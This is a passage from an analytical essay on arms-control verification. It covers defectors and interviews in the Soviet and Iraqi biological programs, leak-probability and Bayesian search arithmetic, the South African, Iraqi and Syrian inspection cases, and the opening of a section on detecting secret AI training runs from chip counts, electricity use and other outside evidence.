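But as soon as Pasechnik defected, the Soviet leadership knew what he could reveal. Smithson writes that the Politburo approved a plan to invite the foreigners only to thoroughly cleaned sites, and that Gorbachev, in a separate document, ordered weapons work to resume once they had left. The first visit came fifteen months after the defection, and by then the staff had memorized their cover stories.

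Kanatjan Alibekov, known in the United States as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. He had been deputy director of Biopreparat and had earlier run one of its largest production plants, so he knew about more of the program than Pasechnik did. He told the Americans about genetic engineering, production capacity and plans for wartime use. Because he had helped host the 1991 visits, he could also confirm that the Soviet side had deceived the inspectors.

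His first American debriefers did not believe much of this. According to Alibek, they cared more about counting weapons than about the advanced research he described, and a leading army scientist dismissed that part as "sheer fantasy". Officials began to accept it only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the sessions. Serguei Popov, another Soviet scientist who moved to America, said intelligence officers waited eight years to debrief him and then hardly asked about his past work.

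The debriefers were right to doubt some of what Alibek said. Several of his claims are still in dispute.

The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union could make, or did make, in a year. American specialists later visited the plant at Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan, under a program that paid to dismantle Soviet weapons facilities. One building contained ten fermenters, each four stories high. Smithson describes the capacities found on such visits as astonishing. They support Alibek's claims about how much the Soviet Union could have made, but a plant that a government keeps ready for war may make very little. To learn how much it actually made, investigators would need production records or stockpiles.

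Alibek also said that in 1988 the military decided to put biological agents on the SS-18, a long-range missile with several warheads. Smithson repeats this as fact. The CISSM slides reject the claim, stating that it does not appear in Alibek's debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed. According to the slides, work on such a warhead started in the 1970s, stalled and was never finished.

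The two sources also disagree about genetically modified agents. Smithson, relying on Alibek and other insiders, writes that the Soviet Union turned some drug-resistant strains into weapons. According to the slides, everything in the stockpile was unmodified, and the newer agents were only tested and ready by 1990.

A witness's job is a rough guide to which of his claims are reliable. Alibek managed production plants, so he is probably more reliable on production than on missiles, which were the Defense Ministry's business. The guide is imperfect because he also says he worked with the general in charge of the 15th Directorate on matching agents to military uses. Claims missing from the early debriefings deserve extra suspicion, since a witness who has become well known has more reason to tell a dramatic story.

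### Interviews in Iraq

Iraq's biological weapons program employed only about 500 people, and its managers openly threatened them. In the late summer of 1991, Rihab Taha, the microbiologist who led the research, made scientists at Salman Pak and Al Hakam sign a document stating that they would be executed if they revealed how far the weapons work had gone.

Iraqi officials known as minders accompanied the inspectors. Richard Spertzel, a former UN biological inspector, told USINFO (2002), a US government news service, that minders steered teams away from sites of interest or arrived so late that a 7:30 departure became 9:30. He recalled that the interviews were full of inconsistencies and that some of the people he questioned lied.

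Inconsistencies can help an inspector who questions several people separately about the same small detail. Managers can rehearse a story about what a plant made, but they cannot prepare an answer to every question about which gate a delivery came through or who signed for it. Suppose that a site has four gates and three employees each invent an answer, choosing at random. The chance that all three name the same gate is:

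1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

If workers agree about the details of a delivery, either they remember a real one or somebody has coached them on it. Agreement about the plant's purpose is much weaker evidence, because everyone may have learned it from the same script. Honest people also forget, so disagreement about an event several years earlier is only weak evidence of lying.

Workers could also explain objects that inspectors had already found. UNSCOM's inspectors noticed letters marked on some Iraqi munitions, and Iraqis conceded that these indicated biological contents. The letters had changed meaning at some point, so the inspectors could not have reliably decoded them from the munitions alone.

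When inspections resumed in November 2002, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, wanted to question Iraqis without an official present or a tape recorder running. UNMOVIC asked 28 people for such interviews and none agreed, according to a United Nations summary on the news site Scoop. In January 2003, Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept. On February 14, Blix told the Security Council, in a report broadcast by PBS, that three people who had previously refused had given private interviews just before his talks in Baghdad, and that nobody had accepted since. By March 7, 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked had agreed to its terms, according to CNN (2003). The IAEA, which was looking for nuclear work, had held two private interviews in the previous ten days.

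Blix complained that a number of people had insisted on having an official present or taping the interview. But a tape would let a frightened scientist prove to the government that he had given nothing away, and a private interview removed that protection. Volunteering for a private interview could look disloyal whatever he said in it. Inspectors could reduce the danger by questioning every employee for the same length of time, so that the security services could not tell who had talked.

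The other remedy was to interview people abroad. The Security Council's resolution of November 2002 allowed inspectors to take Iraqis out of the country with their families. On March 7, 2003, Blix said that it was hard to rule out pressure on witnesses inside Iraq and that he would soon request interviews elsewhere. The IAEA planned to do the same, partly out of concern that other Iraqis were listening in. It was also asking foreign governments for access to Iraqi scientists who had already emigrated. On March 18 the UN withdrew its inspectors (Blix, 2003, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*), and the war began before they could take anyone abroad for an interview.

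Scientists who went abroad would still have faced some pressure, because they might have left parents, cousins and colleagues behind, and the government would have known who had gone.

Blix called the private interviews informative, but they did not settle whether Iraq still had biological weapons. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had no active biological program. Scientists who denied having one in early 2003 were therefore telling the truth, but inspectors could not give their denials much weight. If 95 of every 100 workers in a real program would deny it out of fear, and all 100 would deny having a program in a country without one, a denial lowers the odds of a violation by only 5 percent.

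### How likely is a leak?

Inspectors might hope that, in a large enough program, somebody will eventually talk without being asked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published in the journal *PLOS ONE*, tried to calculate how long a secret can last. Suppose that each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so within *t* years is then:

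1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*)

Grimes estimated *p* from three American secrets that insiders had exposed.

| Exposed secret | People, at most | Years kept | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Denial of treatment in the Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

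He assumed that each secret had had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For the surveillance program, his formula gives:

1 − (1 − ln 2 ÷ 6)^(1/30,000) ≈ 0.00000409

The figure of about 4 in a million therefore follows from his assumptions. He chose the lowest of the three rates to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

About 30,000 of Biopreparat's staff worked on weapons, and 16 years passed between its founding and Pasechnik's defection. If the number of staff was constant, the chance of at least one leak was:

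1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^(30,000 × 16) ≈ 86 percent

Grimes's own formula combines the years slightly differently and gives 84 percent. He later corrected an error in it, but the correction does not change results for a constant number of people (Grimes 2016, *Correction*). For Iraq, with about 500 people over the 12 years from the program's revival in 1983 to its exposure in 1995, the same calculation gives only 2.4 percent.

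These results depend heavily on which of the three cases the rate comes from. With the FBI's rate, Iraq's 2.4 percent becomes 77 percent. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, and those may have been more likely to leak than most. He acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his other choices more than make up for it. All three cases also come from a country with a free press, where the insiders did not face the punishments that Taha had put in writing, so a rate based on them may be much too high for Iraq.

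It is also unclear whom to count. Grimes notes that only people who know about the deception can expose it. If the share of Biopreparat's weapons staff who knew was the same as at Koltsovo, about 214 people knew (30,000 × 30 ÷ 4,200), and the chance of a leak over 16 years falls from 86 percent to 1.4 percent. The 1.4 percent is probably too low, because Grimes calculated the leak rate for the surveillance program by dividing by all NSA employees, many of whom knew nothing. The rate among those who did know must have been higher. The estimate also leaves out scientists without clearance, who could report what they had guessed.

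People also do not decide independently whether to talk. Grimes assumes that they do, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* keeps that assumption. In the Soviet program, fear kept nearly everyone silent for years, and then three insiders came forward between 1989 and 1992, as the state fell apart. At Grimes's rate, the chance of at least two more leaks in the three years after the first would have been about 5 percent. The crisis probably made leaving easier for all three at once.

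Governments can survive several leaks, though Grimes also treats one as enough to end a secret. Smithson describes an American intelligence assessment of March 1980 that drew on four Soviet sources for the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk. The most important was a doctor who had talked to colleagues treating the victims and knew that the victims' symptoms did not fit the official story about contaminated meat. The Soviet government kept to that story, and its biological weapons program continued for more than a decade.

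Iraq's secret came out within the 12 years, although the formula put the chance of that at 2.4 percent. One unlikely outcome does not refute the rate. But Grimes leaves outside investigators out of his calculation, and UNSCOM had forced Iraq to admit production by studying its purchases. Iraq admitted the weapons after Hussein Kamel, who had run the program, defected. The formula counts him the same as a laboratory assistant, though he could reveal far more.

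Inspectors therefore cannot infer much from silence. If the 86 percent estimate were right, 16 years without a leak would cut the odds of a hidden program of that size to about one-seventh of their earlier value, but if the 1.4 percent estimate were right, the odds would hardly change.

### From a witness to a place or a document

A single witness can also be wrong. In 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons program, including seven mobile production units. Secretary of State Colin Powell emphasized the mobile units in his speech to the Security Council in February 2003. The Iraq Survey Group later found no credible evidence for them, and a presidential commission traced the claim to one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. A British claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes also depended on a single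 uncorroborated source.

Pasechnik was also a single source at first, but the governments he informed sent people to look at the buildings he had described, and a second person from the same institute later supported his account. Officials' expectations also affected how they treated each witness. Alibek's debriefers rejected true statements about Soviet research that they found hard to imagine, while Curveball told analysts something they already believed.

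Inspectors can check a statement about a place far more easily than one about a purpose. According to Smithson, Iraqi soldiers who moved and guarded biological bombs in 1991 may have thought the bombs were chemical. Such a soldier would have been wrong about the contents but could still have led inspectors to the air base or railway tunnel where Iraq hid the bombs. At Soviet institutes, two KGB departments kept the secret records, and an assistant without clearance might have known which office held them. Inspectors could then have found answers in those records that the assistant couldn't give, as UNSCOM later did in the boxes from the Iraqi chicken house.

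Kelly used testimony this way in Russia. He says defectors and satellite images helped in planning the later visits, and he considers credible defectors crucial to his teams' conclusions. But defectors' leads could go out of date, because a government that learns who has left can work out what to move. Sometimes a government is already moving things, as Iraq did before the 1991 war when it shifted its containers of bulk agent from place to place. Even a truthful witness could have sent inspectors there to an empty site.

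## When can inspectors say that nothing is hidden?

If inspectors find an empty building, the country may be innocent, or they may have followed a bad lead or arrived too late. Finding nothing is still evidence of innocence, and a simple calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### The arithmetic of a clean search

Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a hidden program, and a planned search has a 50 percent chance of finding one. Out of 100 such states, 20 would have programs, and inspectors would catch ten of them. The other ten would pass along with the 80 states that have no program, so a state that passes would still have an 11 percent chance (10 in 90) of having one. If the search had only a 10 percent chance of finding a program, 18 states with programs would pass, and that chance would be 18 percent (18 in 98).

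If *p* is the suspicion before the search and *d* is the chance of detection, the suspicion after a clean result is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

The formula assumes that inspectors never mistake an innocent state for a guilty one. To lower a 20 percent suspicion to 1 percent, they would need a search with a 96 percent chance of finding a hidden program if one exists.

Few searches of a whole country come close to that, mainly because inspectors can visit so few places. Suppose a state has one hidden plant among 100 candidate sites. Inspectors visit 20 at random and have an 80 percent chance of recognizing the plant if they reach it. Their chance of finding it is:

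20/100 × 0.8 = 16 percent

If inspectors have a 16 percent chance of detecting a hidden program, a clean result lowers a 20 percent suspicion that one exists only to about 17 percent. Perfect instruments would raise the chance of detection to 20 percent, while doubling the number of visits instead would raise it to 32 percent.

Knowing where to look helps more. If a defector or a satellite image lets inspectors choose 20 sites with a 70 percent chance of including the plant, their chance of finding it rises to 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8), the same as from 70 random visits. If they find nothing, the suspicion now falls to about 10 percent. The IAEA relies on such tips to search for undeclared nuclear facilities, and Baker notes that national intelligence agencies provide them voluntarily.

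The list of candidate sites may be wrong. If there is a 30 percent chance that the plant is at a site not on the list, then even visiting all 100 listed sites gives only a 56 percent chance of finding it. Two searches that each have a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden plant would together have a 75 percent chance if they were independent, but the second may add nothing if both teams use the same faulty list.

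Nobody knows *d* exactly for a real country, and it varies with what the state is hiding. A search that would almost certainly find a large factory might miss a laboratory in a private house. Two governments can therefore draw different conclusions from the same clean result because they disagree about how good the search was or how suspicious they should have been before it began.

### South Africa, the cooperative case

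South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them, and then let inspectors in. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 10, 1991, and signed a safeguards agreement on September 16. Four days later, the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material was complete.

*Nuclear verification in South Africa*, by three IAEA officials (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), describes how the work began in November 1991, when a team of senior inspectors arrived. The team spent several months checking that the declared inventory was correct. They compared the inventory with operating and accounting records from the years of production and analyzed the type and quantity of the material. South Africa had a large nuclear industry, so the team needed a lot of help from its hosts to get into closed plants and find old operating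 records.

South Africa did not tell the team what the highly enriched uranium in the inventory had been for. On March 24, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that it had come from a nuclear deterrent that the government had since dismantled. Von Baeckmann and colleagues mention seven devices, while Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, counts six. De Klerk said in his speech that the government had planned seven and finished six, which explains the difference.

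South Africa kept its former bombs secret for the first 16 months of inspections. This did not necessarily break its agreement, which required it to declare its nuclear material but not the material's history. Inspectors could therefore have been satisfied with the inventory without knowing about the weapons program.

After the speech, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team and told it to examine the former program as well. South Africa invited the agency to all the sites associated with that program, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). At a site in the Kalahari Desert, inspectors watched workers disable two shafts that had been dug for nuclear tests.

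The team's hardest technical job was to work out how much bomb-grade uranium South Africa had ever made. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small product, rich in the isotope uranium-235, and a much larger stream of waste that contains less of it. The plant cannot create or destroy uranium-235, so over its lifetime:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste + losses

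Inspectors could use this equation to check whether the declared product was all there had been. The difficulty is that a tiny error in measuring the waste can look like a missing bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has produced 1,000 tonnes of waste and its operators recorded the share of uranium-235 as 0.01 percentage points too high:

1,000,000 kg × 0.0001 = 100 kg

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, so an error as small as 100 kilograms would hide enough for four bombs.

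The IAEA's first calculations for South Africa's pilot enrichment plant showed an apparent discrepancy. Inspectors re-examined the operating records with the help of South African staff, and in September 1993 the IAEA told its members it was reasonable to conclude that the plant's output was consistent with the uranium fed into it. Stumpf (1995), of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, called this work a "completeness investigation". It took nearly two years from the first inspection. The IAEA did not draw its broader conclusion, which covers undeclared activities anywhere in a state, until years after South Africa brought an Additional Protocol into force in 2002.

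Some doubt remained, because finding that two quantities are consistent cannot exclude a loss smaller than the measurement error. *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*, a short account written while inspectors were there, also reports South Africa's statement that it had already destroyed all the weapon components, drawings and computer software. Although inspectors can weigh uranium, they cannot show that nobody kept a copy of a drawing. Even the program's starting date is uncertain. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites both an American intelligence report that gives 1973 and de Klerk's statement that the decision came as early as 1974.

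The doubt about dates hardly affected the main question, whether South Africa still had a bomb or the material for one. The political circumstances supported the measurements on that question. De Klerk had voluntarily disclosed the weapons program, and in 1994 his party lost power to its former enemies, who had little reason to hide a stockpile for him.

### Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003

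Demetrius Perricos, one of the IAEA officials who described the South African work, later directed UNMOVIC's inspections in Iraq. He had wide access there too, but much less evidence.

The Security Council's resolution of November 2002 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice. Between November 27 and March 18, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before. The IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites by March 7. The teams went to factories, ammunition depots, universities, farms, presidential sites and private houses. In February, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had almost always let inspectors in promptly and that he had seen no convincing evidence that it knew their destinations in advance. By then UNMOVIC had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results so far agreed with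 Iraq's declarations.

Inspectors found violations. They found a dozen empty warheads for chemical rockets at a depot, and they judged that Iraq's declared Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. Iraq began destroying those missiles on March 1 and had destroyed about 70 by the time the inspectors left. But the inspectors found no chemical or biological stockpile. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said on March 7 that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons program.

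Iraq could not resolve the old questions about its weapons. The declaration it submitted in December 2002 was about 12,000 pages long but, according to Blix, contained little new evidence on them. In March 2003, UNMOVIC sorted the questions into 29 groups in a working document. One was about the roughly 6,000 chemical bombs that an Iraqi air force document had called into question in 1998. Blix now put the number at 6,500. Others were about the nerve agent VX and anthrax.

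### Why Iraq could not prove a true denial

Iraq said that it had made about 8,500 liters of anthrax and secretly destroyed all of it in 1991. Inspectors could not confirm this because they still had no firm figure for how much Iraq had produced or destroyed. The American government, citing United Nations estimates, said that Iraq's materials could have yielded more than 25,000 liters. In early 2003 Iraq proposed using advanced methods to measure how much anthrax it had dumped at one site. Even if the test had confirmed all 8,500 liters, Iraq could still have had 16,500 left if it had produced 25,000. Blix told the Security Council on March 7 that any measurement of the amount destroyed would have to be followed by efforts to establish how much Iraq had produced.

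Iraq also gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. Blix thought the list could be useful, since the lack of evidence about that destruction was a main reason for calling the chemicals unaccounted for. But the people listed lived under a government that had threatened scientists with execution, so inspectors could not simply accept their accounts. As with the missiles, wreckage was easier to check than testimony. Iraq dug up the remains of biological bombs it had blown up in 1991, and inspectors could eventually account for most of the 157 bombs.

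Fear of Saddam Hussein kept some Iraqis from giving the inspectors a better account, even though the truth would have helped Iraq in 2003. Rihab Taha, who had led the biological research, later told American investigators that her staff had dumped anthrax near one of his palaces in 1991, and that they kept quiet about the place because they feared how he would react.

A state in Iraq's position might have had no way to prove its innocence. No outsider had watched Iraq destroy the weapons, and because Iraq had forged documents before, any document it produced in 2003 might have looked like another forgery.

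### How Washington and London read the gaps

The American and British governments took the missing quantities as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. The British government said in a September 2002 dossier that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush listed the anthrax, botulinum toxin and nerve agent that Iraq had not accounted for, and said that Saddam Hussein had given no evidence of destroying them. In February, Secretary of State Powell said that Iraq had, by a conservative estimate, 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons agent.

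In February, Blix told the Security Council that something unaccounted for might exist, but that nobody should jump to the conclusion that it did.

The two governments had some reason for their suspicion. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, and UNSCOM had once accepted false accounts of its missiles and chemical weapons. Someone who starts out nearly certain will also stay nearly certain after a moderately good search finds nothing. If analysts begin 95 percent sure that weapons exist, and a search with a 50 percent chance of detecting them finds nothing, the analysts should still be 90 percent sure. For a failed search to lower that to 50 percent, it would need about a 95 percent chance of detection.

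Donald Rumsfeld, the American defense secretary, said in 2002 that the absence of evidence was not evidence of absence. By the formula above, this is true only if the search had no chance of finding anything. UNMOVIC had a fair chance of finding a large stockpile or a working factory, and foreign intelligence agencies were telling it where to look. Blix later said that only three of the sites they suggested had yielded anything, and none of these held banned weapons of the kind the agencies suspected. Every empty site should have lowered confidence in the intelligence as well as in the existence of the weapons, because the same agencies supplied both the tips and the 95 percent certainty.

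On March 7, less than two weeks before the invasion began, Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The American-led Iraq Survey Group had more than a thousand staff and, unlike any inspectors before it, could question imprisoned leaders, read captured files and enter any building in an occupied country. Its main report, published in the autumn of 2004 under Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible signs that it had resumed production. Iraq's nuclear program had also ended in 1991. The group judged that Iraq had given up its biological program by 1996, when UNSCOM destroyed the plant at Al Hakam. It also thought that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions ended. He had left some doubt about whether he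 still had them because he feared Iran.

Inspectors in 2003 had therefore been right about stockpiles and large-scale production, but they had missed some things. The Survey Group learned that Iraq's intelligence service had run small undeclared laboratories to research chemicals and poisons, apparently for its own operations. By 2006, American-led forces had also recovered about 500 chemical munitions from before the 1991 war, many of them corroded. Although these were left over from the old program, they mean it was never literally true that nothing was hidden in Iraq.

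Even after nearly two years of searching an occupied country, the Survey Group could not answer every question. In an addendum of March 2005, it judged an official transfer of weapons to Syria unlikely, but it could not rule out an unofficial movement of limited materials. The security situation had kept it from finishing that investigation.

### Syria's declaration under Assad

In Syria, some of the gaps in the accounts did turn out to be hidden weapons. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped remove the declared chemicals in 2014 and destroy them. The OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

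The OPCW could never say that Syria's declaration was complete. A special team began examining it in 2014, and the Assad government amended it more than a dozen times in response to the team's questions. A state may amend a declaration to correct an honest mistake, but Syria's changes often followed evidence that it had left something out. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

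When Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, OPCW officials distinguished between weapons that Syria might never have declared and declared weapons whose fate nobody could check. With the second group, inspectors faced much the same problem as in Iraq, where the government said weapons were gone but could not show what had happened to them.

The inspectors had better grounds for suspicion in Syria than in Iraq. Syria claimed in 2013 to have declared everything, but investigators repeatedly concluded that government forces used chemical weapons after that year, and the declaration could not explain where those weapons had come from. In Iraq in 2003, no comparable attack or sample pointed to weapons that still existed.

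### What access since December 2024 has shown

The new Syrian government invited the inspectors back. They had information about more than 100 locations that might have been involved in the chemical program, besides the 26 Assad's government had declared. Between March 2025 and May 2026, they visited more than 20, took 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts.

The results came slowly. In August 2025, inspectors sampled rotting buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and a substance it breaks down into. Four more samples in January 2026 revealed a second agent. The Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents that month and another three, with more than 7,500 pages, in March. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, a senior UN official told the Security Council in January that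 at least two of the visited locations might be sites Syria should have declared. By May, the number of possible undeclared sites had risen to at least four.

That month, a team visited several high-priority locations in the northern coastal and central areas and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026) reports that Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. The authorities also found materials for making sarin and said they had detained 18 people, including senior officers and former experts.

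In June, Syria amended the declaration again. It added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions that Assad's government had concealed, Foreign Minister Asaad Al-Shaibani said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. The Turkish news site Haberler reported that a UN official told the Security Council the inventories matched the latest declaration. At the same meeting, the American representative said the weapons being destroyed included empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, types linked to attacks in Khan Sheikhoun and Ghouta, according to Anews' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026).

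The discoveries confirm that inspectors were right to withhold a clean finding for more than a decade. Russia, Assad's former ally, disputes this. In September 2026 its UN ambassador said Moscow had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against the former government and accused the OPCW of dragging out the process, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). But this objection is harder to sustain now that Syria's own government has added the weapons to its declaration.

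Syria's new government is cooperating, but inspectors still cannot establish how much remains. Many of the people who ran the program served the old government, which Al-Shaibani says hid or destroyed records. Land mines and damaged buildings make some sites dangerous. The OPCW withdrew its staff in March 2026 because of the security situation and did not resume work in Syria until conditions improved. Syria says Israeli strikes have also halted the work at times. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location that the new authorities had reported to inspectors but had not kept secure, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

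In March 2026, the OPCW reported that it had begun reassessing Syria's whole chemical weapons program, including a full inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions. France told the Security Council that the May discoveries were "only just beginning" to reveal what Syria had hidden, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. In November, the Syrian state news agency SANA reported that the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said a team had identified more equipment probably related to making or using chemical weapons. As long as inspectors keep finding things at new sites, they have little reason to think that the sites they have not yet visited are empty.

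Governments restored Syria's voting rights at the OPCW before they had a final answer about its weapons. They had suspended the rights in 2021 and made their return conditional on several steps, including a full declaration of its weapons and answers to all outstanding questions. In November 2025, the members empowered the Executive Council to restore the rights on the basis of progress. The OPCW reported in May 2026 that Syria had not completed any of the steps, but the Council restored the rights that July, citing "constructive engagement" (AP, 2026). This may encourage the new government to keep helping, but the decision was a judgment about Syria's behavior and did not certify that its declaration was complete.

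### What made a finding of absence credible

| Case | Cooperation | Records | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1991–1993 | Broad, with the weapons disclosed in 1993 | Production records survived; weapon drawings did not | All sites of the past program | Uranium consistent with past production |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Prompt entry, little new evidence | Almost none for the secret destruction | Any site, for less than four months | No stockpile found; old questions open |
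| Syria, 2013–2024 | Grudging, with repeated amendments | Incomplete and inconsistent | Restricted by the government | Declared stock destroyed; declaration incomplete |
| Syria since December 2024 | Strong | Many boxes recovered, others lost | More than 20 of over 100 extra locations by May 2026 | Undeclared weapons found; full extent unknown |

Access alone did not decide these cases. UNMOVIC could enter almost any building in Iraq, yet it could not confirm what had happened to liquids that Iraq had poured away 12 years earlier. In South Africa, inspectors had a plant's records, could calculate its total output, and could compare that figure with the uranium they could measure. The plant's output set an upper limit on what the government could be hiding. Inspectors could not set such a firm limit for Iraq's anthrax because they did not know how much Iraq had grown.

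When a state opens its archives, inspectors are more likely to find a hidden program if there is one. An innocent state is usually more willing to open them, so the offer itself lowers suspicion. But a guilty state can imitate some kinds of cooperation, such as letting inspectors into a building it has already emptied, which is why prompt entry in Iraq persuaded so few people in Washington. Handing over original production records is riskier for a guilty state because inspectors might find a contradiction in them. The new Syrian government has gone further by handing over papers and sites that prove Syria's declaration was false, although it can blame the previous government for that.

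Credibility also depends on how much the inspectors claim. After 22 months, the IAEA could support a finding about South Africa's uranium, but it could not have certified that no engineer had kept a drawing at home. In Iraq, UNMOVIC might have been able to rule out a large working factory after some more months, but a small laboratory or a few old shells could have stayed hidden from it for years. Inspectors can give a useful answer by stating the smallest thing their search would probably have found. Governments can then decide whether anything smaller would be dangerous enough to worry about.

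## Can a secret AI training program be found from outside?

Inspectors need to know how big an AI program is before they can state the smallest one their search would probably have found. A large training run needs many thousands of chips and as much electricity as a fair-sized city, but a test of a new idea may need only one machine in an office.

### The size of a large run

Consider a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50 times the figure that Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, give for the most powerful systems of that year. Suppose the owner uses H100 chips at 40 percent of their full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and wants to finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Each chip then contributes:

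10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.46 × 10^21 FLOP

The number of chips needed is:

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 145,000

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw:

145,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 200 megawatts (MW)

The assumption about power is close to what a real site needs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives figures of 200,000 chips and 300 MW for Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by the AI company xAI. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

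The assumption about time matters more. An owner willing to wait a year could do the same run with about 40,000 chips and 56 MW.

Technical progress also makes the program smaller. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite estimates that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, and that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third. If both trends continued for two years, an equally capable model would need only:

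200 MW ÷ (1.6² × 3²) ≈ 9 MW

An experiment of 10^21 FLOP is tiny by comparison. Eight H100s at the same 40 percent would finish it in under four days:

10^21 ÷ (8 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 312,500 seconds, or 3.6 days

Those eight chips would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten American homes.

### What could give a large site away

Outsiders could look for a 200 MW site in several kinds of evidence, but each has innocent explanations.

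| Source | What it could show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | More chips reaching a buyer than its declared sites need | Resale, or a commercial site that has not opened yet |
| Data center suppliers | Orders for chillers, transformers and backup generators | A data center without AI chips |
| Electricity use | A large, steady load | A factory or a cryptocurrency mine |
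| Satellite photographs | Large halls, substations and rows of cooling equipment | An ordinary data center |
| Infrared images | Heat from working equipment | Any other industry that gives off heat |
| Financial records | Large purchases or rentals of chips | A company that rents computing power to customers |
| Hiring | AI specialists joining an obscure employer | A start-up guarding a trade secret |

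Suppliers' records alone are weak evidence of AI training because most data centers do other work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to uses other than AI. That share has probably fallen since 2024, but an order for chillers is still little indication of which chips they will cool.

Financial records can expose well-hidden schemes. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report of suspicious activity led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. They suggest that banks could flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware in the same way. This would work better against a private company than against a government, which can pay from a secret budget through a bank it controls.

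Hiring is a useful sign of a secret AI program only while the work needs people with rare skills. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to the most advanced AI. Intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of a group that small. But Scher also expects AI systems to do much of this research within several years, and agencies could not track those systems through job changes or moves.

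Intelligence agencies could also look for the patterns that a large training run produces in network traffic, a technique included in *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 survey of verification methods. The survey also covers instruments that detect a site's physical emissions. These can help with underground facilities, but they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

### Electricity and its look-alikes

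If outsiders can measure a site's energy use, they can estimate how much computation it could have done. Wasil and colleagues caution that such estimates may catch only large violations. Like a count of chips, the measurement cannot distinguish training from permitted work.

National electricity figures are too coarse to reveal a 200 MW site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30,000 MW of AI demand would equal about 90 percent of power capacity in Britain, 50 percent in France and 25 percent in Japan. By the same estimates, a 200 MW site would take 0.6 percent in Britain, 0.3 percent in France and less than 0.2 percent in Japan. An analyst would need figures for individual customers or power lines to notice such a site.

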